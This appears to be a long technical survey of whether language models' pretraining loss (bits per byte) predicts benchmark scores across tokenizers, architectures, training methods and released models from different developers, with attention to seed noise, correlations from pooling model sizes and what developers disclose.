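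When Wang and colleagues ran the token models' layers four times for each prediction, most of the BPB gap between token and byte models with equal parameter counts disappeared. These token models still had worse BPB than the ordinary byte models, but they scored higher on question answering. On CUTE, a test of manipulating the letters and words in a text, the smallest byte model, with 200 million parameters, scored 99%, while the largest token model, with 3 billion, scored 81%. Reading letters directly helps a model with such tasks, but this advantage barely affects BPB averaged over ordinary text.

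### Why the tokenizer hardly moves the loss-to-loss curve

These results seem to conflict with those of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that changing the tokenizer barely moved the curve relating loss on general text to loss on benchmark answers.

The studies conflict mostly because they cover different ranges of models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues followed models of different sizes from early in training to the end, so the losses varied widely. The models in Meister's main results had the same number of layers and nearly the same amount of training. Excluding one outlier, the standard deviation of their bits per byte on held-out text was only about 0.009.

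A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that loss on benchmark answers rises and falls exactly with loss on general text, except that each tokenizer adds a random shift of about 0.01 BPB. The correlation between the two losses is then

spread / √(spread² + 0.01²),

where the spread is the standard deviation of the loss on general text. With a spread of 0.3 BPB, the correlation is 0.999 and the points appear to lie on one curve. With a spread of 0.009, it is 0.67. If the vertical axis showed a test score as noisy as GSM8K's, the correlation would fall to about 0.44, even though the tokenizers had the same effect throughout.

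The two designs also measure different outcomes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues plotted the loss on correct answers, which includes the format term, while Schaeffer and Koyejo compared BPB with scores. A tokenizer that made the options more probable without changing the model's choice would lower the loss but not change the score. The models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves used only two vocabularies, too few to show how tokenizers differ in general.

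Their design can detect a shift as large as the one caused by changing the training data, but it can't rank similar tokenizers. Meister's experiments can test whether small differences in BPB predict differences in scores. Weak correlations in that narrow range do not imply that large differences are uninformative.

In Meister's experiments, BPB varied far more with scale than with the tokenizer. With one BPE tokenizer, BPB was 0.807 for a model with about 600 million parameters and 0.713 for the 1.27-billion-parameter model, which also trained on more text. That gap is about ten times the standard deviation across tokenizers. Apart from the outlier, every larger model had a lower BPB than every smaller one. Pooling the two sizes would make BPB correlate strongly with any score that improves with scale, just as pooling sizes produced the correlation of 0.989 that Tao and colleagues reported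 for their vocabulary measure.

### How large a gap has to be

Random variation between training runs limits how small a difference these experiments can detect. Meister retrained five configurations three or four times each, changing only the seed, and found a standard deviation of 0.00109 BPB. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.0015 BPB, and a gap below about 0.003 BPB could easily be chance. A gap of 0.003 BPB is 0.4% of these models' BPB, or about 0.009 nats per token at 4.3 bytes per token.

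Many published rankings of tokenizers depend on smaller gaps. The 20 tokenizers with the lowest BPB in Meister's results are within 0.007 of one another, and most neighbours in the ranking are less than one standard deviation apart. One of the 20 was a control that matched another tokenizer on every statistic in the main results, yet their BPB differed by 0.0015. Benchmark scores are even noisier. For the models trained on mathematics and code, the standard deviation of the MBPP score between seeds was 6.4 percentage points, more than any difference between neighbours in that ranking.

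A gap above 0.003 BPB is probably real for the text it was measured on, but it may not carry over to other text or larger models. One tokenizer, built from text in only six languages, had a BPB of 0.7127 on the held-out mixture, slightly better than the 0.7131 of a similar tokenizer built from all 31. But its average BPB across the 31 languages, weighted equally, was worse, at 1.182 against 1.161. About one pair of tokenizers in eight changed order between the models with 600 million parameters and those with 1.27 billion.

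Evaluators also need to check that the tokenizer encodes all the text. Three of Meister's tokenizers, built from English alone, lacked 32 of the 256 possible byte values and silently deleted those bytes. Because the models never had to predict them, their BPB on code looked better than it should have. One of these tokenizers gave a BPB of 0.371 on code, and rebuilding it with all 256 values raised that to 0.399. The deleted bytes caused this difference of 0.028, which is far larger than the random variation in BPB on held-out text.

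A difference in BPB must be much larger to predict which model will score higher than to be detectable. The unigram tokenizer in the earlier table had a better grammar score than the BPE one, even though its BPB was about 0.02 higher, nearly 20 times the variation between seeds. Meister's two model sizes differed by about 0.09 BPB, and scale had a much larger effect than nearly any tokenizer. The experiments do not establish where between 0.02 and 0.09 a difference in BPB starts to predict scores reliably, and the threshold probably depends on the task.

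## Experiments that change the architecture or the training method

Two models with the same tokenizer and training data can reach the same loss even if they differ in size, architecture or training method. Calling such models equally capable can mean that the base models score equally when prompted, or that the models would be equally good after further training, for instance on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The evidence for equal base-model scores is much better.

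Two base models with the same average loss over a corpus can score differently on a test, because their losses on the test's answers can differ.

### Model size and amount of training

The largest of these experiments is in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Du, Zeng and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. They trained more than 30 models with the same architecture, tokenizer and corpus, which was four parts English to one part Chinese. They trained three of these models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They saved checkpoints of these three about every 43 billion tokens and tested them on six tasks in each language. The table gives the English results.

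| Task | What it tests | Rank correlation of loss with score | When scores begin to rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions, from memory | −0.996 | From the start |
| HellaSwag | Plausible continuations | −0.996 | From the start |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | −0.978 | From the start |
| RACE | Reading comprehension | −0.977 | From the start |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | −0.975 | At a loss of about 2.2 |
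| MMLU | Exam questions | −0.804 | At a loss of about 2.2 |

On each task, the checkpoints of all three models fell along one curve. A small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a larger one that reached the same loss sooner. This overlap is better evidence than the correlations, which would be high anyway over such a wide range of losses.

Du and colleagues then trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. Their results also fell on common curves, but all the models scored close to chance on MMLU, GSM8K and the two similar Chinese tasks. The evidence on these harder tasks therefore comes from only three models.

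As a further check, Du and colleagues read losses and scores off the published graphs for LLaMA, a family of Meta models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Most points again followed one trend on six question-answering and common-sense tasks, except that during the first tenth of its training, the 65-billion-parameter model scored below smaller models with the same loss. They suspect that smoothing in the published graphs caused this, but they had no checkpoints to test the idea.

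The threshold of 2.2 was the same for MMLU, GSM8K and the similar Chinese tasks. To check whether it came from scoring answers as right or wrong, Du and colleagues also used two continuous measures on the exam questions. The probability of the correct option began to rise at the same threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, started to improve earlier. But models with a loss above 2.2 did no better than a model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25, which gets a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. These models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning which answer was right.

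Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. A loss threshold also implies a threshold in size. With the amount of data fixed, their scaling law is L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters and the other symbols on the right are fitted constants. If an ability appears at a loss of η, it appears at a size of

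N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

The figure of 2.2 applies only to their corpus and tokenizer.

### Repeated and altered text

Developers who run short of new text can repeat what they have or use another model to paraphrase it. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how much this extra text helps. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion tokens of new text, and added up to 120 billion repeated or paraphrased tokens. They then extended the Chinchilla scaling law to

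L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β,

where D is the number of new tokens and D′ the number of extra ones. Here η is the value of an extra token relative to a new one, from 0 to 1, and it falls as the developer adds more extra text.

Repeated or paraphrased tokens lower the loss less than new tokens would. But when Qin and colleagues plotted benchmark results against validation loss in bits per byte (BPB), runs with new, repeated and paraphrased text all fell on the same curve. Repetition and paraphrasing changed how much training a model needed to reach a given loss, but apparently not how well it did on the benchmarks at that loss. This is a little surprising for paraphrasing, which changes the style of the training text.

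These models were too small to answer many hard questions correctly, so on GSM8K, HumanEval and similar benchmarks, the researchers measured BPB on the reference answers instead of accuracy. They measured accuracy on five easier benchmarks, including HellaSwag and RACE.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, changed the prediction task itself. They trained 150-million-parameter models on the same 75 million tokens many times over. Some models had to cope with random wrong tokens in their input, read half the passages backwards, or sometimes predict a token further ahead than the next one. The researchers then measured every model's loss on ordinary next-token prediction and its average score on five benchmarks. These are five of the eight models:

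| Training method | Validation loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.000 | 41.0% |
| Backwards | 3.910 | 42.5% |
| Wrong tokens (15%) and further ahead | 3.909 | 41.2% |
| Further ahead | 3.870 | 43.3% |
| Wrong tokens (5%), backwards and further ahead | 3.792 | 42.9% |

Two models with almost the same loss differ by 1.3 percentage points in score, and the model with the lowest loss doesn't have the highest score. These differences are weak evidence against the base-model claim because guessing would score about 40%. Nearly all of the difference between the two best scores comes from COPA, a test about causes and effects. Without COPA, those two models both average about 39.1%. Chen and colleagues treat the scores as too noisy to support fine distinctions between the methods.

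### The perplexity-capability correspondence

Lourie and colleagues use the term "perplexity-capability correspondence" for the claim that base models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities if they were pretrained on the same data. They credit the finding to Mayilvahanan and colleagues, but the nearly identical curves for Llama and Mamba models in that study showed loss on correct answers, not accuracy.

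If the correspondence between loss and ability holds across architectures, researchers can compare architectures without predicting benchmark scores. An architecture that reaches every loss with less compute must also reach every ability with less compute, even if nobody knows at which loss a given ability appears. Lourie and colleagues therefore propose tuning small models thoroughly, comparing how their losses fall with scale, and testing along the way whether the correspondence still holds.

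Lourie and colleagues compared transformers with normalization layers before each main block (pre-norm) and after it (post-norm). These layers keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range. The comparison covered 384 pre-norm and 1,151 post-norm configurations with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. On several tasks easy enough for such small models, including ARC-Easy, both designs followed the same trend of accuracy against loss. Pre-norm's loss fell faster with scale over the sizes tested, which agrees with the field's eventual preference for it.

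This is a useful check, but it covers only small models, easy tasks and a modest change in design. Moving the normalization layers hardly affects a model's parameter count or its computation per token. Other changes in architecture affect both, and the correspondence does not seem to hold for them.

### Memory and reasoning at the same loss

An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides parts of the network into many subnetworks called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. The model might have 10 billion parameters but use only 1 billion for each token. A developer can therefore add parameters without increasing the computation per token.

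For *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained families of mixture-of-experts models under fixed compute budgets, varying the total parameters, the parameters active for each token and the number of experts chosen. Among models with identical training loss, those that used more active compute were more accurate on reasoning tasks. Results on memory tasks improved as total parameters increased, whereas reasoning was best at a particular ratio of training tokens to parameters. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) likewise concludes that adding experts improves memorization more than reasoning. It tested memory with questions about facts from Wikipedia, which was part of the training data.

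The average loss can hide such a difference. Suppose that 10% of tokens depend on knowing a fact and 5% on working something out. The table gives invented losses for two models, in nats per token.

| Kind of token | Share of text | Model with more parameters | Model with more computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 10% | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Reasoning | 5% | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Everything else | 85% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
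| Average | | 2.03 | 2.03 |

The averages are equal, but one model would do better on a trivia quiz and the other on mathematics problems.

Looped models run the same layers several times for each token, so unlike mixtures of experts, they do more computation per stored parameter than an ordinary transformer. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) compares looped and ordinary transformers at equal validation loss. The researchers tested each model every 20,000 steps, starting at step 120,000, and fitted a straight line relating score to loss. Loss predicted scores very well on memory tasks. On tasks that needed more reasoning, looped models tended to score higher at the same loss, especially on simple building blocks of reasoning.

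The looped models had worse perplexity overall, so a developer who compared only losses would have underrated their reasoning. However, the comparison relies on fitted lines, which assume that scores change steadily with loss.

*Loop the Loopies!* (2026) offers an explanation for the advantage. To name the capital of the country where Frida Kahlo was born, a model must first find Mexico and then look up its capital. A looped model can run the same lookup layers again after finding Mexico. An ordinary transformer runs each layer only once, so it may have already passed the layers that store the capital by the time it finds Mexico. Poorly designed looped models may not gain this advantage, because they can drift, "overthink" or stop making real use of the extra passes.

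The mixture-of-experts results are hard to reconcile with those of Du and colleagues. A dense model's computation per token grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters, so their 32-billion-parameter model did about 21 times as much as their 1.5-billion-parameter one. If extra computation improves reasoning, the larger model should have scored higher on GSM8K at the same loss, but Du and colleagues saw no difference. One speculative explanation is that another effect cancelled the benefit of the extra computation. A larger dense model reaches a given loss with fewer training tokens per parameter, and Nakamura and colleagues found that reasoning suffers when that ratio is too low.

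Dense models of different sizes may also perform differently at equal loss. In an earlier study by Xie and colleagues, larger models learned tasks from examples in the prompt better than smaller models with similar perplexity.

### Equal loss before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a particular task, starting from a model's existing parameters. The loss depends only on the model's predictions, and very different sets of parameters can produce the same predictions. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ internally in ways that affect how well they learn during fine-tuning.

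Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, demonstrated this with models that had 2 to 730 million parameters. Most were masked language models, which fill in a hidden word using the text on both sides of it. The researchers generated artificial text from known probabilities, so they knew the lowest possible loss and could train models until they nearly reached it. They then either fine-tuned each model or trained a simple classifier on its internal representation of the text, and measured the accuracy on new tasks. They found three ways to get different results from models with almost the same loss:

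- **Train for longer.** Accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped falling, by 1.6 percentage points on one artificial dataset and 4.0 on another.
- **Use a larger model.** This raised accuracy by 2.0 to 6.9 points, depending on the dataset.
- **Change the training algorithm.** The researchers added a second objective designed to make the model worse at later tasks. Its loss was 3.206, against 3.204 for ordinary training, but its accuracy on one task was 83.1% instead of 89.9%.

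A hypothetical model whose internal representation consists only of the correct probabilities would have the lowest possible loss, 3.196, but a classifier trained on those probabilities got only 71.2% on the same task. The ordinary model's representation evidently contained useful information that the correct probabilities alone did not.

Liu and colleagues found that accuracy was higher when the loss was "flatter", meaning that small changes to the parameters raised it less. They measured flatness by summing the loss's second derivatives with respect to each parameter. On another task, the sum was 8.0 for the ordinary model and 19.3 for the model with the harmful objective. They also proved that, near the lowest possible loss, the randomness of ordinary training pushes a model towards flatter regions, which may be why longer training helped.

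Du and colleagues point out that large language models are still far from the lowest possible loss, and that their tests used prompting instead of fine-tuning. The 2022 experiments therefore don't contradict those results, but do show that models with equal loss can differ in ability after further training.

### Weight decay

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in ordinary language models trained on real text. Weight decay shrinks every parameter θ slightly at each training step by subtracting γλθ, where γ is the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, and λ is the weight decay, usually 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.001, a parameter would shrink by 0.01% per step at a weight decay of 0.1 and by 0.1% at a weight decay of 1.0.

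Han and colleagues trained five groups of models, changing only the weight decay within each group. They fine-tuned the models on 12 tasks, six of which required written reasoning. The table shows which tested weight decay gave the lowest pretraining loss and which gave the best average result on the six reasoning tasks.

| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best weight decay for loss | Best weight decay after fine-tuning |
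|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the model with the lowest loss was not the best one after fine-tuning. The clearest case is the OLMo-2 group trained on 140 tokens per parameter. The losses were 2.6088 with the default weight decay of 0.1, 2.6208 with 0.3 and 2.7064 with 1.0. Both models with higher losses did noticeably better than the default model after fine-tuning, even though the one trained with a weight decay of 1.0 had a perplexity about 10% higher.

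The cause is probably again the models' internal representations. With higher weight decay, a simple classifier could more easily identify a text's topic or sentiment from these representations, and models for which this was easier tended to do better after fine-tuning. Higher weight decay also narrowed the gap between training and validation loss, a sign that the models were memorizing less of their training data.

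Lower loss still tended to go with better results after fine-tuning. Each group had at most ten models, none with more than 4 billion parameters. Han and colleagues caution that in very large models, or those trained for much longer, a clearly lower loss may help more than higher weight decay does.

Further training can also change behavior it does not target. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes two versions of a model trained to find greatest common divisors through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Their final accuracy was nearly the same, at 59.4% and 58.7%, but one version's refusal rate fell by 16.9 percentage points and the other's by only 6.1. Comparing them only on arithmetic would have missed this difference. The two versions apparently saw different text late in pretraining, so this is not a test of equal loss with the data held fixed.

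## Comparisons of released models from different developers

Models from different developers differ in tokenizer, data, architecture and training method all at once, whereas the controlled experiments changed these one at a time. But when developers publish their models' weights, anyone can measure the models' loss on the same text under the same rules and check whether those with lower loss score higher on benchmarks.

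### Thirty-one models on recent text

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that such comparisons can work. It tested 31 base models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters. Nineteen were general-purpose models, including Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Mistral's models. Nine specialised in code and three in mathematics. Among the general-purpose models, Mixtral was a mixture of experts and Jamba combined transformer and Mamba layers.

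The researchers used separate text and benchmarks for each ability. They measured loss on 131 million characters of web text for knowledge and common sense, 98 million characters of Python for coding, and 101 million characters of research papers for mathematics. They chose the newest text they could get, from June to October 2023, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it.

Every model used a context window of at most 1,900 tokens, which was long enough for any of the benchmark questions. The window moved forward 512 tokens at each step. The researchers reported the loss in bits per character (BPC).

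They then fitted a straight line to score against loss. A correlation of −1 would mean that every model lay exactly on a downward-sloping line. The last column gives the typical distance between a model's score and the line.

| Benchmark | Text used for the loss | Correlation | Typical error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Web | −0.881 | 1.6 |
| MMLU | Web | −0.890 | 2.1 |
| TriviaQA | Web | −0.951 | 2.2 |
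| HumanEval | Python | −0.903 | 5.0 |
| MBPP | Python | −0.916 | 5.5 |
| MATH | Mathematics papers | −0.899 | 3.3 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics papers | −0.922 | 6.8 |

Averaging the benchmark scores for each ability gave correlations of −0.935 for knowledge (with a typical error of 1.9 points), −0.937 for coding (4.0 points) and −0.953 for mathematics (3.1 points).

In the published figures for the 19 general-purpose models, 170 pairs of models have different losses on web text. In 152 of those pairs (89%), the model with the lower loss has the higher average score on the knowledge benchmarks.

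The correlation depended on matching the text to the task. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared loss on web text with mathematics scores, or loss on code with knowledge scores. For MMLU, measuring loss on textbooks instead of web text strengthened the correlation from −0.890 to −0.930. When the models solved mathematics problems by writing programs, loss on a mixture of Python and mathematics papers correlated more strongly with scores than loss on either alone. The amount of text mattered less, and the correlation for knowledge stopped improving at about 3 million characters.

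Some of the choices behind these figures limit how far they apply. For MMLU, the researchers showed each model the question without the options and took the option with the highest probability as its answer, to avoid rewarding models that had practised multiple-choice questions. But models seem to differ much less on this version than on the usual one. In *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, open base models score about 39–50% on a version without options and about 43–77% on the usual version with five worked examples.

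Huang and colleagues also left the three Qwen models out of the mathematics correlations because they found signs that these models had trained on problems from GSM8K and MATH, including some of MATH's test questions. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, averaged 58.1 on the mathematics benchmarks with a loss of 0.415 BPC. Jamba averaged 42.7 with almost the same loss, 0.417. Leaving Qwen out makes sense for studying how loss relates to general ability, but predicting the largest Qwen model's score from Jamba's would have given a result 15 points too low.

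Similarly, in the coding results, a DeepSeek-Coder model with 6.7 billion parameters had a higher loss on Python than Jamba (0.262 against 0.244) but also a higher average score (46.6 against 35.1). The researchers suspect that DeepSeek trained its code models on private data resembling the benchmarks, but they could not check this.

### A curve instead of a line for code

In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the coding test with newer models and found no clear correlation. They attributed this more to the test than to the loss, because the benchmarks covered only short Python exercises and base models often failed to present their answers in a usable form. StarCoder2-3B, for example, returned 136 empty answers on an extended version of MBPP.

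They therefore built a broader test in several programming languages, with tasks that included writing, explaining and repairing code and predicting what it does. They also trained every model briefly on 4,995 examples to teach it the expected answer format, which cut StarCoder2-3B's empty answers to one. They measured loss on 17 million characters of code from GitHub projects created between May and November 2024.

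The logarithm of the score was now nearly linear in BPC, with a correlation of −0.956, so each equal fall in BPC multiplied the score by about the same factor. If a fall of 0.05 BPC raised a score from 20 to 25, the next two falls of 0.05 would raise it to about 31 and then 39. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier straight line was one end of this curve. The curve must eventually flatten because scores cannot exceed 100.

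The evidence that a curve fits better than a line is not very strong. The typical error was 0.057 for the curve and 0.115 for the line, but the first figure appears to be in logarithms of the score and the second in the score itself, so they may not be comparable. The choice between a curve and a line matters for forecasting a future model's score, but not for ranking two existing models, since the score rises as loss falls under both.

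The fit was also worse on individual tasks and on the database language SQL. On one benchmark with many programming languages, a 1.5-billion-parameter model beat the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family because it did better at C and C++. The researchers concede that their fit isn't accurate enough to calculate a benchmark score from loss.

### Which websites rank models correctly

The studies so far chose their text by subject. *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto, 2024) instead measured the loss of 90 public models on pages from 9,841 web domains, such as wikipedia.org. It then calculated how well loss correlated with benchmark scores for each domain.

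For every pair of models, the measure is how far ahead the better-scoring model ranks on loss, as a fraction of the whole list. The average over all pairs is one-third when loss and score put the models in the same order. Multiplying this average by three gives approximately the ordinary rank correlation.

In a later experiment, they used the average score on 22 benchmarks and two collections of web text. For unfiltered text, the rank correlations ranged from about −0.2 to 0.96, depending on the site. For text that other researchers had filtered for quality, they ranged from about 0.7 to 0.99, and most were above 0.87. Almost any site in the filtered collection would therefore rank the models much as the benchmarks do, but a badly chosen site in the unfiltered collection could give a ranking that is weakly negatively correlated with the benchmark ranking.

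Among thousands of domains, a few will have high correlations by chance. Thrush and colleagues checked for this by leaving out a fifth of the models at a time and predicting their ranks from the rest. The predictions were generally accurate, even for models with unusual architectures or very large or small vocabularies. They were less accurate for models with unusual training data, such as the Phi models. This agrees with the controlled experiments, in which training data affected the relation between losses far more than architecture did.

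The researchers also trained new models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, on text from the domains with the highest correlations. This raised benchmark scores when they selected from unfiltered text, but not from text that was already filtered. The gain on unfiltered text makes it less likely that the correlations were a coincidence.

### Four base models on the Pile

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares four large base models from three developers. DeepSeek measured each model's loss in bits per byte (BPB) on a test set from the Pile and tested all four on the same 31 benchmarks. These include NaturalQuestions, which tests factual knowledge, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

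| Model | BPB | HellaSwag | NaturalQuestions | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.542 | 89.2 | 41.5 | 84.4 | 52.8 | 83.5 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.548 | 88.9 | 40.0 | 87.1 | 64.4 | 89.3 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 0.606 | 87.1 | 38.6 | 78.4 | 51.4 | 81.6 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.638 | 84.8 | 33.2 | 85.0 | 58.3 | 88.3 | 54.4 |

On HellaSwag and NaturalQuestions, models with lower loss score higher. On the other four benchmarks, Qwen2.5 scores higher than both Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V2, even though it has the highest loss of the three. Its loss is 0.096 BPB higher than Llama's, a gap as large as the one between the two model sizes in Meister's tokenizer experiments, yet it scores higher than Llama on 14 of the 31 benchmarks, mostly those involving exams, mathematics or Chinese.

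DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 have nearly equal losses on the Pile test set, but DeepSeek-V3 scores more than 11 points higher on both MMLU-Pro and MATH. DeepSeek-V3's training data had a larger share of mathematics and code than V2's. The Pile is a broad, mostly English collection of text, so a model could improve greatly at mathematics without lowering its average loss on the Pile by much. Parts of the test set may also have leaked into some models' training data, since the Pile has been public for years.

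DeepSeek produced all of these figures with its own testing system. This kept the settings the same for every model, but DeepSeek had an interest in how its competitors scored.

The same report compares two mixture-of-experts models that DeepSeek trained on the same data, each with 15.7 billion parameters. One was also trained to predict an additional token ahead. Both had a loss of 0.729 bits per byte on the Pile, but the model trained to predict the additional token scored 31.4 on GSM8K, against 25.4 for the other, and 26.8 on HumanEval, against 20.7. Each model was trained only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

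### Eighty models on text from 2026

DeepSeek's more recent table of base models, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares only its own models. The closest counterpart from 2026 that compares models across developers is *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen), which measures how well 80 base models compress text collected in July 2026. It uses 500 samples from each of 14 categories, including news, fiction, physics papers and Python, with each sample cut short enough that every model could process all of it. It reports the compressed size as a percentage of the original. A byte has eight bits, so 10% equals 0.8 BPB.

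Loss on papers and code had a rank correlation of −0.884 with MMLU scores (95% interval −0.942 to −0.783). This is similar to the result of Huang and colleagues, although the prompts here included the answer options and the models answered with a letter.

The paper does not list each model's MMLU score, but the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for four of the same models. Three are from Alibaba, and the fourth, OLMo-3-7B, is from the Allen Institute for AI. The table lists those scores alongside the models' losses, converted to BPB.

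| Model | News | Python | Average of 14 categories | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.724 | 0.386 | 0.558 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.685 | 0.397 | 0.564 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.722 | 0.398 | 0.572 | 71.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.694 | 0.440 | 0.603 | 62.1 |

Loss on Python and the average loss both rank the four models in the same order as their MMLU scores. Loss on news does not, because OLMo-3-7B predicts news better than Qwen3.5-4B but scores 12 points lower on MMLU. The table has only four models, three of them from the same developer, so the agreement on Python is not strong evidence that code is the right text for predicting exam scores.

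Models with similar average losses can also differ widely on particular types of text. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B average 0.543 and 0.544 BPB, but Llama is better on news (0.641 against 0.689) and Qwen is better on Python (0.379 against 0.406). Tan and colleagues calculated how much better or worse each of the 80 models did on each type of text than its general level would suggest. (The paper's text defines that level by the model's average loss, but a caption defines it by the model's size.) Models that did unusually well on code tended to do so on scientific papers too, with a correlation of 0.84, but the correlation between code and news was about zero.

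### Why size makes the overall correlation so strong

As with Tao and colleagues' vocabulary measure, pooling models of very different sizes produces a strong correlation even if loss is a poor guide to choosing between two models of the same size. Developers usually train larger models with more compute too, which lowers the loss and raises the scores further. Suppose that two developers each release three models, with these invented results:

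| Size | Developer X: BPB | Developer X: score | Developer Y: BPB | Developer Y: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.70 | 40 | 0.69 | 38 |
| Medium | 0.60 | 55 | 0.59 | 53 |
| Large | 0.50 | 70 | 0.49 | 68 |

The correlation across all six models is −0.99. Yet at every size, the model with the lower loss has the lower score.

Size has a large influence on the loss of real models too. Tan and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts loss from the number of parameters alone, and it accounted for 91.5% of the variation among their 80 models. Models typically fell about 0.023 BPB from the curve. According to the curve, doubling a model from 7 to 14 billion parameters lowers its loss by about 0.027 BPB, so differences between developers' models of the same size matter almost as much as a doubling.

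The 19 general-purpose models of Huang and colleagues fall into four size groups. Subtracting each group's average loss and average knowledge score weakens the correlation between the two from −0.935 to −0.58, so loss is still somewhat informative about models of similar size. Among the seven smallest models, the correlation is −0.81, and Mistral 7B has both the lowest loss and the highest score. Among the six largest, the correlation is −0.31, and ranking by loss puts only 7 of 14 pairs in the right order. But those six models all score between 61.0 and 63.2, so small errors in the scores could easily reorder them.

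The scatter around the fitted line shows how large a difference in loss has to be. On the knowledge benchmarks, a fall of 0.01 BPC goes with a rise of about 1.4 points, and a model's typical distance from the line is 1.9 points. When comparing two models, the errors of both count, so the typical error in the predicted difference is 1.9 × √2, or about 2.7 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance that the model with the lower loss actually scores lower is as follows:

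| Difference in loss, BPC | Predicted difference in score | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.4 points | 30% |
| 0.02 | 2.8 points | 15% |
| 0.04 | 5.6 points | 2% |

A difference of 0.04 bits per character (BPC) is slightly larger than the gap between the original Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters. Comparisons on a single benchmark can require a larger BPC gap. On GSM8K, for example, the typical error in the difference between two models' scores is nearly 10 points.

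These odds apply only to models and text like those in the original study. In DeepSeek's table, Llama 3.1's BPB was 0.096 lower than Qwen2.5's, a gap more than twice the largest difference above. Llama 3.1 still scored over five points lower on both MMLU-Pro and MATH.

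## What developers publish, and how outsiders infer a loss from compute

The comparisons in the previous section relied on weights that developers had released. Outsiders normally can't test a closed model such as GPT-4 this way, so they know its pretraining loss only if the developer publishes it. Otherwise they have to estimate it, usually by putting an estimate of the model's training compute into a scaling law that someone else fitted to other models.

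### What developers disclose

In 2022, DeepMind published enough about Chinchilla for other developers to compare their own models with it. Hoffmann and colleagues reported the model's size, number of training tokens, data mixture, and bits per byte (BPB) on each component of the Pile. They also gave its perplexity on WikiText-103, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, as 7.16, compared with 7.75 for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. They advised some caution about these losses because Chinchilla had trained on four times as much data as Gopher and might have seen more of the test text.

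OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company measured loss on text from its internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute, to small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this curve to predict the final loss, and the prediction was accurate.

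Readers can't compare that loss with another model's because OpenAI published it only as a point on a graph, and nobody outside the company can run another model on the private codebase. The graph's compute axis is also relative, with GPT-4's compute set to 1. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it planned to share further details with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

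Meta published more about its largest Llama 3 model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It trained the 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. About 50% of the tokens were general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. For its scaling laws, Meta measured loss on a held-out validation set and the log-probability of the correct answers to benchmark questions. Its account of these experiments doesn't describe the text in the validation set.

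Because Meta released the weights, outsiders don't have to rely on its figures. DeepSeek, for example, measured the same model's BPB on the Pile when it compared DeepSeek-V3 with competing models. But *Olmo 3* notes that Alibaba has not released the base model for Qwen3 32B, so outsiders can't measure its pretraining loss even though Qwen3 32B itself is open.

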